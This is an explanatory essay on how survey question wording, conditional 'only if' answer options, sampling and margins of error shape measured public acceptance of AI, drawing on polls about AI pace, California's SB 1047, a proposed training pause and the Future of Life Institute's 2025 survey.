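# Measuring conditional public acceptance of AI: question wording, "only if" answers, samples and deliberation

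## What does a yes-or-no question about AI measure?

Public opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) relies mostly on surveys to study what people think of the technology and what they want done about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Most of those questions concern AI in general. But many people's acceptance is conditional, meaning they would accept a use of AI only if certain conditions hold. For example, someone might accept software that reads hospital scans only if a doctor checks every result. A question that asks only for support or opposition cannot record such conditions.

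Two American polls from autumn 2026 illustrate the problem. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans. Quinnipiac University released its own poll on September 30. It had 1,202 respondents, according to the Turkish news report *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even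 if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

Neither poll measures what people would accept, although the first suggests that the public wants AI slowed down and the second that it has nearly agreed on terms. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still happily use a chatbot every day. The 86% could include at least three groups. The first would accept AI without the standards but likes the idea of having them, the second would accept AI only with the standards, and the third would reject AI either way but prefers a regulated version to an unregulated one. The condition determines acceptance only for the second group, which could be nearly all of the 86% or hardly any of it.

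Quinnipiac came closer to allowing a conditional answer with a question on pace that had four possible answers. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The first answer is at least partly conditional, since it names what would end the stop. Another item in the same poll made people choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% put safety first and 14% put innovation first, which helps little in understanding people who want both.

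### The blank in the question

Let A(i, x, c) equal 1 if person i accepts use x of AI under conditions c, and 0 if not. The use x might be software that reads hospital scans. The conditions c cover whatever could matter to the person, such as who checks the output, who pays for mistakes, where the data goes, and what it costs. For a given x, some people have A = 1 under all conditions, some have A = 0 under all conditions, and the rest, for whom A changes with c, are the conditional accepters.

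An unconditional question asks for support or opposition without specifying c, how the AI would be built or used. Nobody can picture a technology in use under no conditions, so each respondent assumes some, c(i), probably without noticing. The pollster then reports the average of A(i, x, c(i)), but a hospital or legislature needs the average of A(i, x, c) for one particular c that is the same for everybody.

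Of ten invented people asked about the scan-reading software, three accept it under any conditions, three reject it under any conditions, and four accept it only if a doctor checks each result. If all ten have just read a news story about a hospital that replaced its radiologists, they picture software with no doctor checking it, the four say no, and the poll shows 30% support. If they have instead all seen a film in which a doctor and a computer go over a scan together, the four say yes and support is 70%. Nobody has changed their mind, since every value of A is the same in both cases.

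Suppose that, of ten people, three always accept a medical use of AI, three never do, and four accept it only if a doctor checks the result. If two of those four assume a doctor's check when they answer, the poll shows 50% acceptance, and a headline writer will call the public divided. Another ten people, five who always accept and five who never do, would produce the same 50%. A law requiring a doctor's check would raise support to 70% in the first group and leave it unchanged in the second. An unconditional poll cannot distinguish the two groups, however many people answer it.

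Pollsters sometimes state a condition in the question, and support then changes. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* includes a Politico poll on data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. With no condition stated, 37% would support a new one in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. So a good part of the 37% must have assumed that the data center would have little effect on their bill, although the question didn't say so.

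When a question leaves out the conditions for using AI, people's answers also depend partly on the conditions they predict. A woman who would accept the scan reader with a doctor's check may still tell a pollster no because she expects the hospital to drop the check as soon as money gets tight. Her "no" then measures her distrust of the hospital. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a reason to suspect that many Americans expect poor conditions.

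### What respondents had in mind

Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, tried to find out what respondents fill in when a question about AI leaves details unspecified. The post starts from a puzzling difference between two 2025 surveys. By its account, Americans in an Ipsos poll split almost evenly, 42% to 41%, on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while in a Pew survey 50% were concerned about AI and only 10% were excited.

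Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The shares were 10%, 50% and 38% in June 2025, and 9%, 52% and 37% a year later. Second Raven left out the 38%, which makes the puzzle look larger than it is. One would expect many people whose views depend on conditions to answer "equally". Dreksler and colleagues warn against the same omission with a British example, in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks. Those two figures suggest a pessimistic public if one leaves out the 43% who thought risks and benefits were equal.

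The two pollsters also asked about different things. Ipsos asked people to judge products and services, while Pew asked how they felt about a trend, and a person can find a product useful and still be uneasy about it. Ipsos has also found unease in a poll reported by RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, where 63% of American adults agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous.

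On October 30, 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement, "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks," to a census-matched sample of 500 US adults. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, others of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some of a futuristic AI unlike anything they used. Second Raven also sorted people by the reasons they gave. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of the sample had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, privacy, or large corporations keeping the gains. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

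This fits the idea of a blank very well, but it deserves some suspicion. Second Raven grouped people by what they said in the interview, after they had already answered, rather than assigning them at random to think about themselves or about society. Someone who dislikes AI for any reason may mention jobs and privacy when an interviewer asks why. So the figures cannot show that thinking about society turns people against AI, though Second Raven predicts that opinion will become more negative as more people do so. The post also recommends AI-assisted interviews like its own as a remedy for bad polling, so Second Raven has a stake in finding fault with ordinary polls.

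Simple arithmetic also limits the claim. Let s be the share of people who weigh society, and suppose each group keeps answering as it did. Agreement is then 62 − 31s percent and disagreement 10 + 29s percent. With s = 0.36, this gives about 51 and 20, close to what Second Raven found. Agreement and disagreement are equal only when s reaches 0.87. No value of s produces the Ipsos result of 42% agreement and 41% disagreement, because when agreement is 42%, disagreement is only 29%. Second Raven calls its 50-to-20 result "familiar", but a 30-point lead is not a near tie. The two surveys must differ in something besides the mix of private and social thinking, maybe the answer options, the sample or the date. Second Raven also did not ask anyone the Pew question, so it has not explained the contrast it set out to explain.

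What people had in mind was still strongly associated with whether they agreed. Two groups read the same sentence on the same day but thought of different things, and their rates of agreement differed by 31 points.

### Non-attitudes and considerations

So far we have assumed that every respondent has a settled A and has to guess only at c. Political scientists have doubted for sixty years that every respondent has a settled A. Philip Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* used interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides from one interview to the next. If they had been slowly changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but they matched about equally well. The pattern was clearest on whether government should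 leave electric power and housing to private business. On that question, Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest answered more or less as if tossing a coin. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They come from people who have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot, out of politeness or to get on to the next question.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same unstable answers from people who do have views. Both explanations may well be right about AI, where the questions are often vague and the subject is new.

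John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), took a position between them. On his view, people mostly have too many reasons, which he called considerations, and these point in different directions. A question brings a few of them to mind, depending on its wording, the questions before it and that morning's news, and the person answers with a rough average of those few. Suppose a man has ten considerations about AI in hospitals, six favourable and four not, and three of them come to mind at random when the pollster calls. There are 120 possible sets of three, and in 80 of them at least two are favourable. He will therefore say yes two times in three, even though his ten considerations stay the same. In the notation above, Zaller describes how c(i) gets its value and why the same person may give a different one next week.

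A simple precaution is to let people say that they do not know. Only 11% of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues use had such an option. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 question about the pace of AI that was much like AP-NORC's and included "not sure". In that survey, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives AP-NORC's figures for the three corresponding answers as 64%, 27% and 8%, which leaves about 1% for everyone else. Unsure people in the AP-NORC survey seem to have mostly chosen "right pace" or "too slow", which suggests that "too fast" is the firmer opinion. But the surveys were seven months apart and run by different pollsters, so only a split-ballot experiment,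 which gives random groups different versions of a question, could settle this.

The share of people without an opinion also depends on the question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 1% of 1,330 adults were not sure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, but 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating it. People find it much easier to give a general view than to say who should do what, and the conditions they might set for accepting AI are mostly details of the second kind.

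### Samples, weights and margins of error

All of this would be true even if a pollster could interview the whole country. Pollsters interview only a sample, and how they recruit it also affects the results.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. AP-NORC drew its respondents from a panel that NORC recruits in this way. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments, from which the pollster selects a sample with the right mix of characteristics such as age and region. In a self-selected sample, people decide to answer one particular survey or government consultation, so those who care most tend to take part. Dreksler and colleagues give sampling methods for 112 studies in the database. Of these, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some adjustment to make them representative,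 and 43% used unadjusted online samples.

Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it. If graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the population, the pollster counts each graduate as two thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a third. This corrects the share of graduates, but it does not correct for traits the pollster has not measured. If people who join online panels like technology more than others of the same age and schooling, the weighted result will still reflect their extra enthusiasm. Dreksler and colleagues also cite a Pew study in which 4% to 7% of respondents from online opt-in sources gave bogus answers, which leaned positive and so could be counted as support in a poll about AI.

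The margin of error is the range within which the result would usually fall if only the luck of the draw were at work. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p, at the usual 95% level, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

This comes to about 3 percentage points when p is one half and n is 1,000. For AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews it would be 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9 because unequal weights and the panel's design reduce precision. Its sample is about as informative as a simple random sample of 1,140 people. Margins are larger for smaller groups. Second Raven's society-minded 36% were about 180 people, so each of their figures has a margin of about 7 points, even if we treat them as a random sample. Their 39-to-31 lean against AI could therefore be chance, but the gap between 62% and 31% is too large to be chance.

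The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance in who gets picked. In the hospital example, the imagined conditions shifted support by 40 points. They would have shifted it just as much in a poll of a million people, even though the margin of error would have been near zero.

### Valid for what?

A measurement is valid to the degree that it supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same figure can be valid for one purpose but not for another. Dreksler and colleagues list three broad purposes for opinion data on AI: to understand attitudes and behaviour, to monitor how AI affects people, and to give the public a voice in how companies and governments develop, deploy and govern AI.

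Leaving c blank does limited harm when a question is used to monitor opinion over time. Pew's question on excitement and concern has kept its wording from year to year, so a large swing would mean that either people's views or what the word "AI" brings to mind had changed, and both are worth knowing. AP-NORC's 64% is also good enough for a candidate who wants to know whether "slow down" will go over well at a rally. Predicting behaviour is harder because, as Dreksler and colleagues point out, people who support a use of AI do not necessarily intend to use it themselves.

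The third purpose, writing a rule for an AI model or a clause in a law based on public opinion, requires the most detailed data. The writer has to know which conditions would change people's answers from no to yes, and for how many people. A single figure for support or opposition doesn't show that. Quinnipiac's 86% is more useful because it measures support for something a legislature could pass, and it is decent evidence that a bill requiring independent safety standards would start out popular. But "independent safety standards" doesn't specify who writes the standards, what they test or who may grant exemptions, so each respondent in the 86% also had to fill in those details.

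## How far does the wording of a question move the answer?

A pollster can supply some of those details in the question, and the choice of details may change the result. Researchers measure this effect with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give random groups different versions of the question and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in age, politics, liking for technology and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference.

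Chance affects both groups' results, so the margin of error on a difference is larger than on a single result. If a share p₁ of n₁ people say yes to one version and a share p₂ of n₂ people say yes to another, it is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With 500 people per version and opinion near an even split, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 6 percentage points. When support is around 60%, a pollster needs some 2,000 people per version to distinguish a 3-point difference from chance. Polls by different firms also differ in their samples, dates and earlier questions, any of which can change the answers, yet journalists often compare these polls as if they were a split-ballot experiment.

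### "Forbid", "not allow" and the habit of agreeing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment of this kind. One group of Americans said whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and another group said whether it should allow them. Forbidding the speeches means the same as not allowing them, so the results should have matched. But 46% wanted to forbid the speeches, while 62% did not want to allow them. Excluding people with no opinion, the figures are 54% and 75%. Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and described it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become much more tolerant by then, but the gap remained. In 1974 about 28% would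 forbid the speeches and 44% would not allow them.

Among Rugg's respondents with an opinion, 75% said no to allowing the speeches and 46% said no to forbidding them. If everyone had answered both questions, at least 75 + 46 − 100 = 21% would have said no to both. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz, in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), traced much of the gap to people without strong views, who say no to both questions because allowing and forbidding each sound like a definite act.

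A conditional accepter could easily give the same pair of answers. Someone who would accept a powerful AI system only after an outside safety test, for example, wants the government neither to forbid it nor simply to allow it. So we can't conclude that most people want a ban because most would "not allow" some kind of AI, or that people are happy for companies to go ahead because they oppose a ban.

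Questions about banning AI often come as statements to agree or disagree with, which adds the problem of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Schuman and Presser gave one random group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and another group the statement that social conditions are more to blame. About 60% of the first group agreed, and so did about 57% of the second. These shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% would have agreed with either statement. Some people agree to be polite, and others because it is easier to think of reasons for a claim than against it.

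Agree–disagree and similar formats are still common. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* finds that 27 of the 28 studies it examined on false or conspiratorial statements used agree–disagree, yes–no or true–false questions. It also treats acquiescence as a lasting trait that varies with personality, education and life experience. If people with less schooling acquiesce more, they will look more hostile to AI when responding to a hostile statement and more favourable when responding to a favourable one.

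The Ipsos statement that Second Raven reused, that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, is of this type. Half of the sample agreed and 20% disagreed. If a tenth of the sample would have agreed with any statement, then only 40% really saw more benefits, and the reverse statement, that AI has more drawbacks, would have got 30% agreement and 40% disagreement. The lead for benefits would shrink from 30 points to 10 without anyone changing their mind. For the statement "the government should ban AI that is smarter than humans", acquiescence would raise support while the harshness of "ban" would lower it. Testing a single version can't show which effect is larger.

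### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On April 3 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed such a letter, and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". In response, 69% supported a pause, 13% opposed it, and 18% were not sure. Critics objected that the question mentioned supporters of a pause but no opponents.

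YouGov then ran a split-ballot experiment with three versions of the question. Support was 58% with no background, 61% when the question mentioned the signatories, and 60% when it mentioned the signatories and gave a short opposing view. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, and differences this small could well be chance. The wording that mentioned the signatories had produced 69% support in the first survey and 61% in the second, within about two weeks. The differences between the two surveys, probably in who answered and what else they were asked, mattered more than the changes in wording.

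Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans a more cautious version of the question the same month. This version mentioned only "some" technology leaders in favour, gave the opposing view of others, and offered a neutral answer. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of the public supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. It suggests that its more neutral framing may explain the lower support. The neutral answer may have lowered support at least as much, since a fifth of respondents chose it. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause, against 74% in YouGov's two-sided version.

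A third difference is that Rethink Priorities recruited its sample from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. A Monmouth University poll suggests how much the sample might matter. In January 2023, Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. That 15-point difference in support is five times the 3-point difference between the versions in YouGov's split-ballot experiment.

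The same two organisations' polls differed far more on whether AI would do more good than harm. In the Monmouth poll, 9% expected more good, against 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thinks may have made people imagine something hostile. The answer scales differed too. Allowing about 15 points for differences in samples and dates leaves about 24 points for the description and the scale to explain, but nobody can separate their effects without a split-ballot experiment.

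All these figures date from a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what Americans think of a pause today. Quinnipiac's autumn 2026 poll, in which most people wanted companies to stop or slow down, is a better guide. In newer polls, results are much further apart on whether the federal government should stop states from making their own AI laws. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about this proposal in the spring, without giving arguments for or against it, and 31% supported it, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure. But 75% of the same people wanted AI to be more regulated, and only 11% were unsure about that.

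Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* describes an earlier survey of 1,022 voters by the group, which campaigns for children's safety online. In that survey, 59% opposed a provision in a budget bill that would block state regulation for ten years, and 70% said Congress should not block state laws because doing so could weaken protections for children. Those who gave the second answer endorsed a reason as well as a policy. The surveys differ in date and population, so the rise from 40% to 70% is not a measured effect of wording. But wording could have a large effect on an issue where three people in ten have no opinion.

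### One bill, six polls

Opponents and supporters of California's Senate Bill 1047 produced the fullest set of rival question wordings about a single AI law. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. According to The American Prospect, it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, more than anyone was thought to have spent by then. California's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of the industry's best practices if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

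The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, paid for a poll in May. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring tests of powerful systems, and safeguards if the tests showed that a system could shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or create biological weapons. The description included no objections, and 77% of respondents supported the bill. Support rose to 82% after they heard more about its provisions.

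The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll in August. In that poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would create a new state agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. Support was 28% and opposition 46%. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", while the Chamber replied that it had taken the language on penalties from the bill. Wiener's argument was stronger, because small startups do not spend $100 million on training a model.

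The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, included arguments from both sides. In its July *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59% of Californians supported the bill and 20% opposed it. This did not satisfy critics of AIPI's polls, so it wrote its September questions with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the wording, which covers the new state board, the attorney general's powers, the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the fear that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. In that poll, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

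| Poll in 2024 | Respondents | What they read about the bill | Support | Oppose | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and safeguards, no objections | 77% | not given | not given |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines, bureaucrats, lost jobs, no benefits | 28% | 46% | 26% |
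| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | about 13% |

Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a September survey for another sponsor of the bill, used nearly the same description as David Binder Research had used in May. It had a different pollster and a national sample, yet support was 78%, only a point higher than in May. Changing the pollster, sample and date made little difference when the description was nearly the same, so most of the 49-point gap between the supporters' May poll and the Chamber's poll probably came from the wording.

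The cause of the smaller gaps is less certain. In July, 57% of AIPI's respondents agreed most with the supporters' arguments and 16% with the opponents'. Four weeks later, according to AIPI's *Poll*, 70% sided with the supporters and 16% with the opponents, although the arguments seem to have been much the same. Since AIPI's own results differed by 13 points within a month, the opponents' arguments may not account for the whole 15-point gap between the supporters' May poll and the joint poll.

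Pollsters also influenced the result by choosing which part of the bill to describe. When AIPI asked about single provisions in July, 74% supported safety measures for advanced models, but 53% supported a new government division to oversee them, with 34% unsure. The supporters' description left out the new division, while the Chamber's began with it. This choice alone could have moved support by about 20 points, without any argument or loaded wording.

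### How firm was support for the bill?

Respondents in the joint poll then said which side they agreed with more. After they were given a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. After they were given the names of prominent people and organisations on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15.

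The results by party suggest that the names mattered. Agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats between the question with fuller arguments and the one with names, but went from 46% to 47% among Republicans. The critics listed included the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, while the supporters included Elon Musk, by then a prominent backer of Donald Trump. Many Democrats who knew little about the bill probably, and sensibly, considered who supported it. But the same respondents answered all these questions in order, and the arguments changed along with the names. AIPI and Ball did not run a split-ballot experiment with and without the names, which would have isolated their effect.

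Other results also suggest that many respondents had no settled opinion. In AIPI's July poll, 22% were unsure whether they supported the bill, but 38% were unsure whether their representatives should vote for it. Support fell from 59% to 47% between those two questions, which were asked minutes apart. Another question asked whether the bill was too aggressive, not aggressive enough or just right, apparently with no "not sure" option. On that question 60% chose "just right", and nearly everyone gave an answer, so those who answered must have included at least some people who could not say whether the bill should pass.

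Economic Security Project Action asked its respondents whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, again without a "not sure" answer. They favored signing by 80% to 20%, while the question on support had found 78% in favor, 12% opposed and 10% unsure. On balance, omitting "not sure" added 2 points to support and 8 to opposition. The group's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), nevertheless put the 80% in its headline.

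### Terms and news stories

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether opinion about AI also depends on the word for it or on what people have just read, surveying 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They asked random groups whether AI, robots, or AI and robots together "require careful management". Overall 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the choice of term made no detectable difference. It also made no difference whether a statement that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate referred to the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or gave no period.

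The terms did, however, bring different things to mind. Zhang and Dafoe asked other random groups which of ten products used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports that the term affected the answers for nine of the ten. People therefore pictured different technologies but gave the same verdict on managing them carefully, which is unsurprising when almost nobody opposes careful management. The statement is also an agree–disagree item, and a split ballot that changes only the noun cannot detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, because acquiescence raises agreement equally in every group.

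Zhang and Dafoe also had some respondents read one of three short news articles on an AI arms race between the United States and China. One urged the United States to stay ahead, one quoted Musk and warned of catastrophic war, and one gave a similar warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on the good of all humanity. Respondents then rated two policies, investing more in military AI and cooperating with China. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, which was to lower agreement with military investment. Zhang and Dafoe describe the drop as 27% in one place and slight in another, which is consistent only if 27% is a shift in the average score and not 27 people in every hundred. Three articles and two policies gave six chances to find an effect, so a single clear effect is weak evidence, especially since the similar warning had no clear effect.

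In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found larger effects from short texts about AI and the environment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text about energy savings from AI, a text about its electricity use and emissions, or no text. Each text was attributed to a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read no text gave AI's environmental impact an average score of 8.5. The favourable text raised the score by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable text lowered it by 29.4.

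Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, rising by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length after the unfavourable text and falling by 4.2 after the favourable one. Each change was about a fifth of the change in belief. The fall was not statistically significant, and the rise was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. By contrast, support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems rose by 15.4 points after the favourable text, which was about saving energy in buildings. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference. Brodeur and colleagues found that a text can strongly change what people believe about one effect of AI while barely changing the laws they want, unless the text is about what the law would do.

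Describing machines as if they were people seems to affect public opinion of AI less than critics of such anthropomorphic language fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions, read seven or eight pages about AI, and answer again. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis covered 815 people and 13 outcomes, including loss of control, replacement of workers and overall effect on society. With texts about chatbots and recommendation systems combined, the results for 12 outcomes favoured the conclusion that the language made no real difference, and the result for the other was inconclusive.

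To check that their method could detect a change, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of these participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. The result on society is more reliable, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. These results all come from a single sitting, so years of headlines about machines that think could still have an effect.

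### When does wording matter most?

Changing the background information moved support for the 2023 pause by only 3 points, even though the subject was unfamiliar and wording would be expected to matter most for unfamiliar subjects. Wording may have mattered more for SB 1047 because respondents can understand "a six-month pause" without help, whereas a bill number means nothing to them until the pollster describes the bill. Federal limits on state AI laws are somewhere in between, because people understand the words but 30% have no view on whether such limits would be a good idea.

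One-sided arguments also vary widely in their effect. Mentioning only the people who wanted a pause added 3 points at most, and a one-sided text on emissions moved support for regulation by a few points on a 200-point scale. The Chamber's question had a much larger effect because it changed what people thought the bill would do. Respondents could picture a struggling startup facing a fine of tens of millions of dollars, but the bill was for companies that spend $100 million on a single model.

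In the Politico poll on data centers, support fell once the question added a cost to the respondent's energy bill. A data center that costs its neighbours $50 a month is a different proposal from one that costs them nothing, so this is not a framing effect, which is a change in answers when the same matter is described in another way. The added words changed c in A(i, x, c), and the new answers are evidence about which conditions people accept. Replacing "forbid" with "not allow" leaves c unchanged, so the gap in answers between those two wordings is a fault in the measurement.

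Much of the disagreement over SB 1047 mixed the effect of learning about the bill with the effect of how questions described it. Telling people about the new state board gave them a true and relevant fact, and if their support fell, a legislator should want to know. Calling the board's staff "bureaucrats" added no information about the bill, and mentioning fines on small startups added a condition that was not in it. A single support figure combines these effects, but a pollster could separate them by independently varying the mention of the board, the fines and the loaded words across random groups.

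## What changes when "only if" is one of the answers?

The pollsters who asked about SB 1047 and data centers put the details into the question and offered the usual answers of support, oppose and perhaps "not sure". A pollster can also put a condition into the response options, so that people who would accept AI only on certain terms can say so. How many of them choose that answer depends on the other options. Survey researchers learned a lot about this long before anyone polled on AI, by adding two simpler options, a middle answer and "don't know".

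### Middle answers, "don't know" and the easy way out

In split-ballot experiments in the 1970s, Schuman and Presser randomly gave some people two opposed answers and others the same two plus a middle one. On penalties for using marijuana, for instance, the first group could choose only stricter or lighter, while the second could also say "about the same as now". Offering a middle answer usually raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points. It drew from both sides roughly in proportion, so the ratio between them hardly changed. If opinion is 60 to 40 and a middle answer draws a fifth of each side, the split becomes 48 to 32, still three to two.

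Offering "don't know" had an effect of about the same size. Roughly a fifth of the sample said they had no opinion when the question offered that option, but took a side when it didn't. Schuman and Presser also asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill almost no respondent could have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion on it when "don't know" wasn't offered, and about 10% did when it was.

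An "only if" answer may behave differently, because the people who choose it may not come evenly from both sides. In the hospital example, if all ten people picture the scan-reading software running without a doctor, a yes-or-no question gives 30% support and 70% opposition. When "only if a doctor checks" is added as an answer, four of the opponents choose it. The poll now shows 30% for, 30% against and 40% on condition, so the public no longer looks mostly opposed, but evenly split between support and opposition. A pollster therefore can't simply set the conditional answers aside and interpret the rest as before.

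Some people will choose "only if" because it is easy. Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies surveys, argued in 1991 that to answer carefully, a respondent has to work out what the question means, search her memory, weigh what she finds and match the result to one of the answers. Many people skip some of these steps and settle for the first answer that seems good enough, which Krosnick called satisficing. People are more likely to do this when the question is harder and when they are less able or less motivated.

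"Don't know" is an obvious choice for respondents trying to save effort. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. People with little schooling were the most likely to choose the option, and more people chose it late in the questionnaire. If offering it had removed only answers from people without real opinions, the remaining answers should have been more consistent between interviews, but they were not. Some of the people who chose it must have had opinions they would have given if pressed.

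"Only if it is safe" may be an even more comfortable answer than "don't know", since it sounds thoughtful without committing respondents to a position. The people who choose it could include some who really would accept AI if it were safe, some who have no opinion and some who are in a hurry.

### One distribution, several headlines

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a survey with an "only if" answer in October 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks. They also chose how each should be developed. The table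 combines the firm's groupings with figures from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and three of its rows are partly or wholly calculated by subtraction.

| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
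| In between, which the firm called "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 4% |

The same answers can produce different headlines, depending on how the middle column is grouped. The institute added the people who said "only after" to those who said "never" and reported that 57% were "not bought in". An AI company could use the same answers to report that only 17% want expert-level AI never to exist. The institute also reported that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development".

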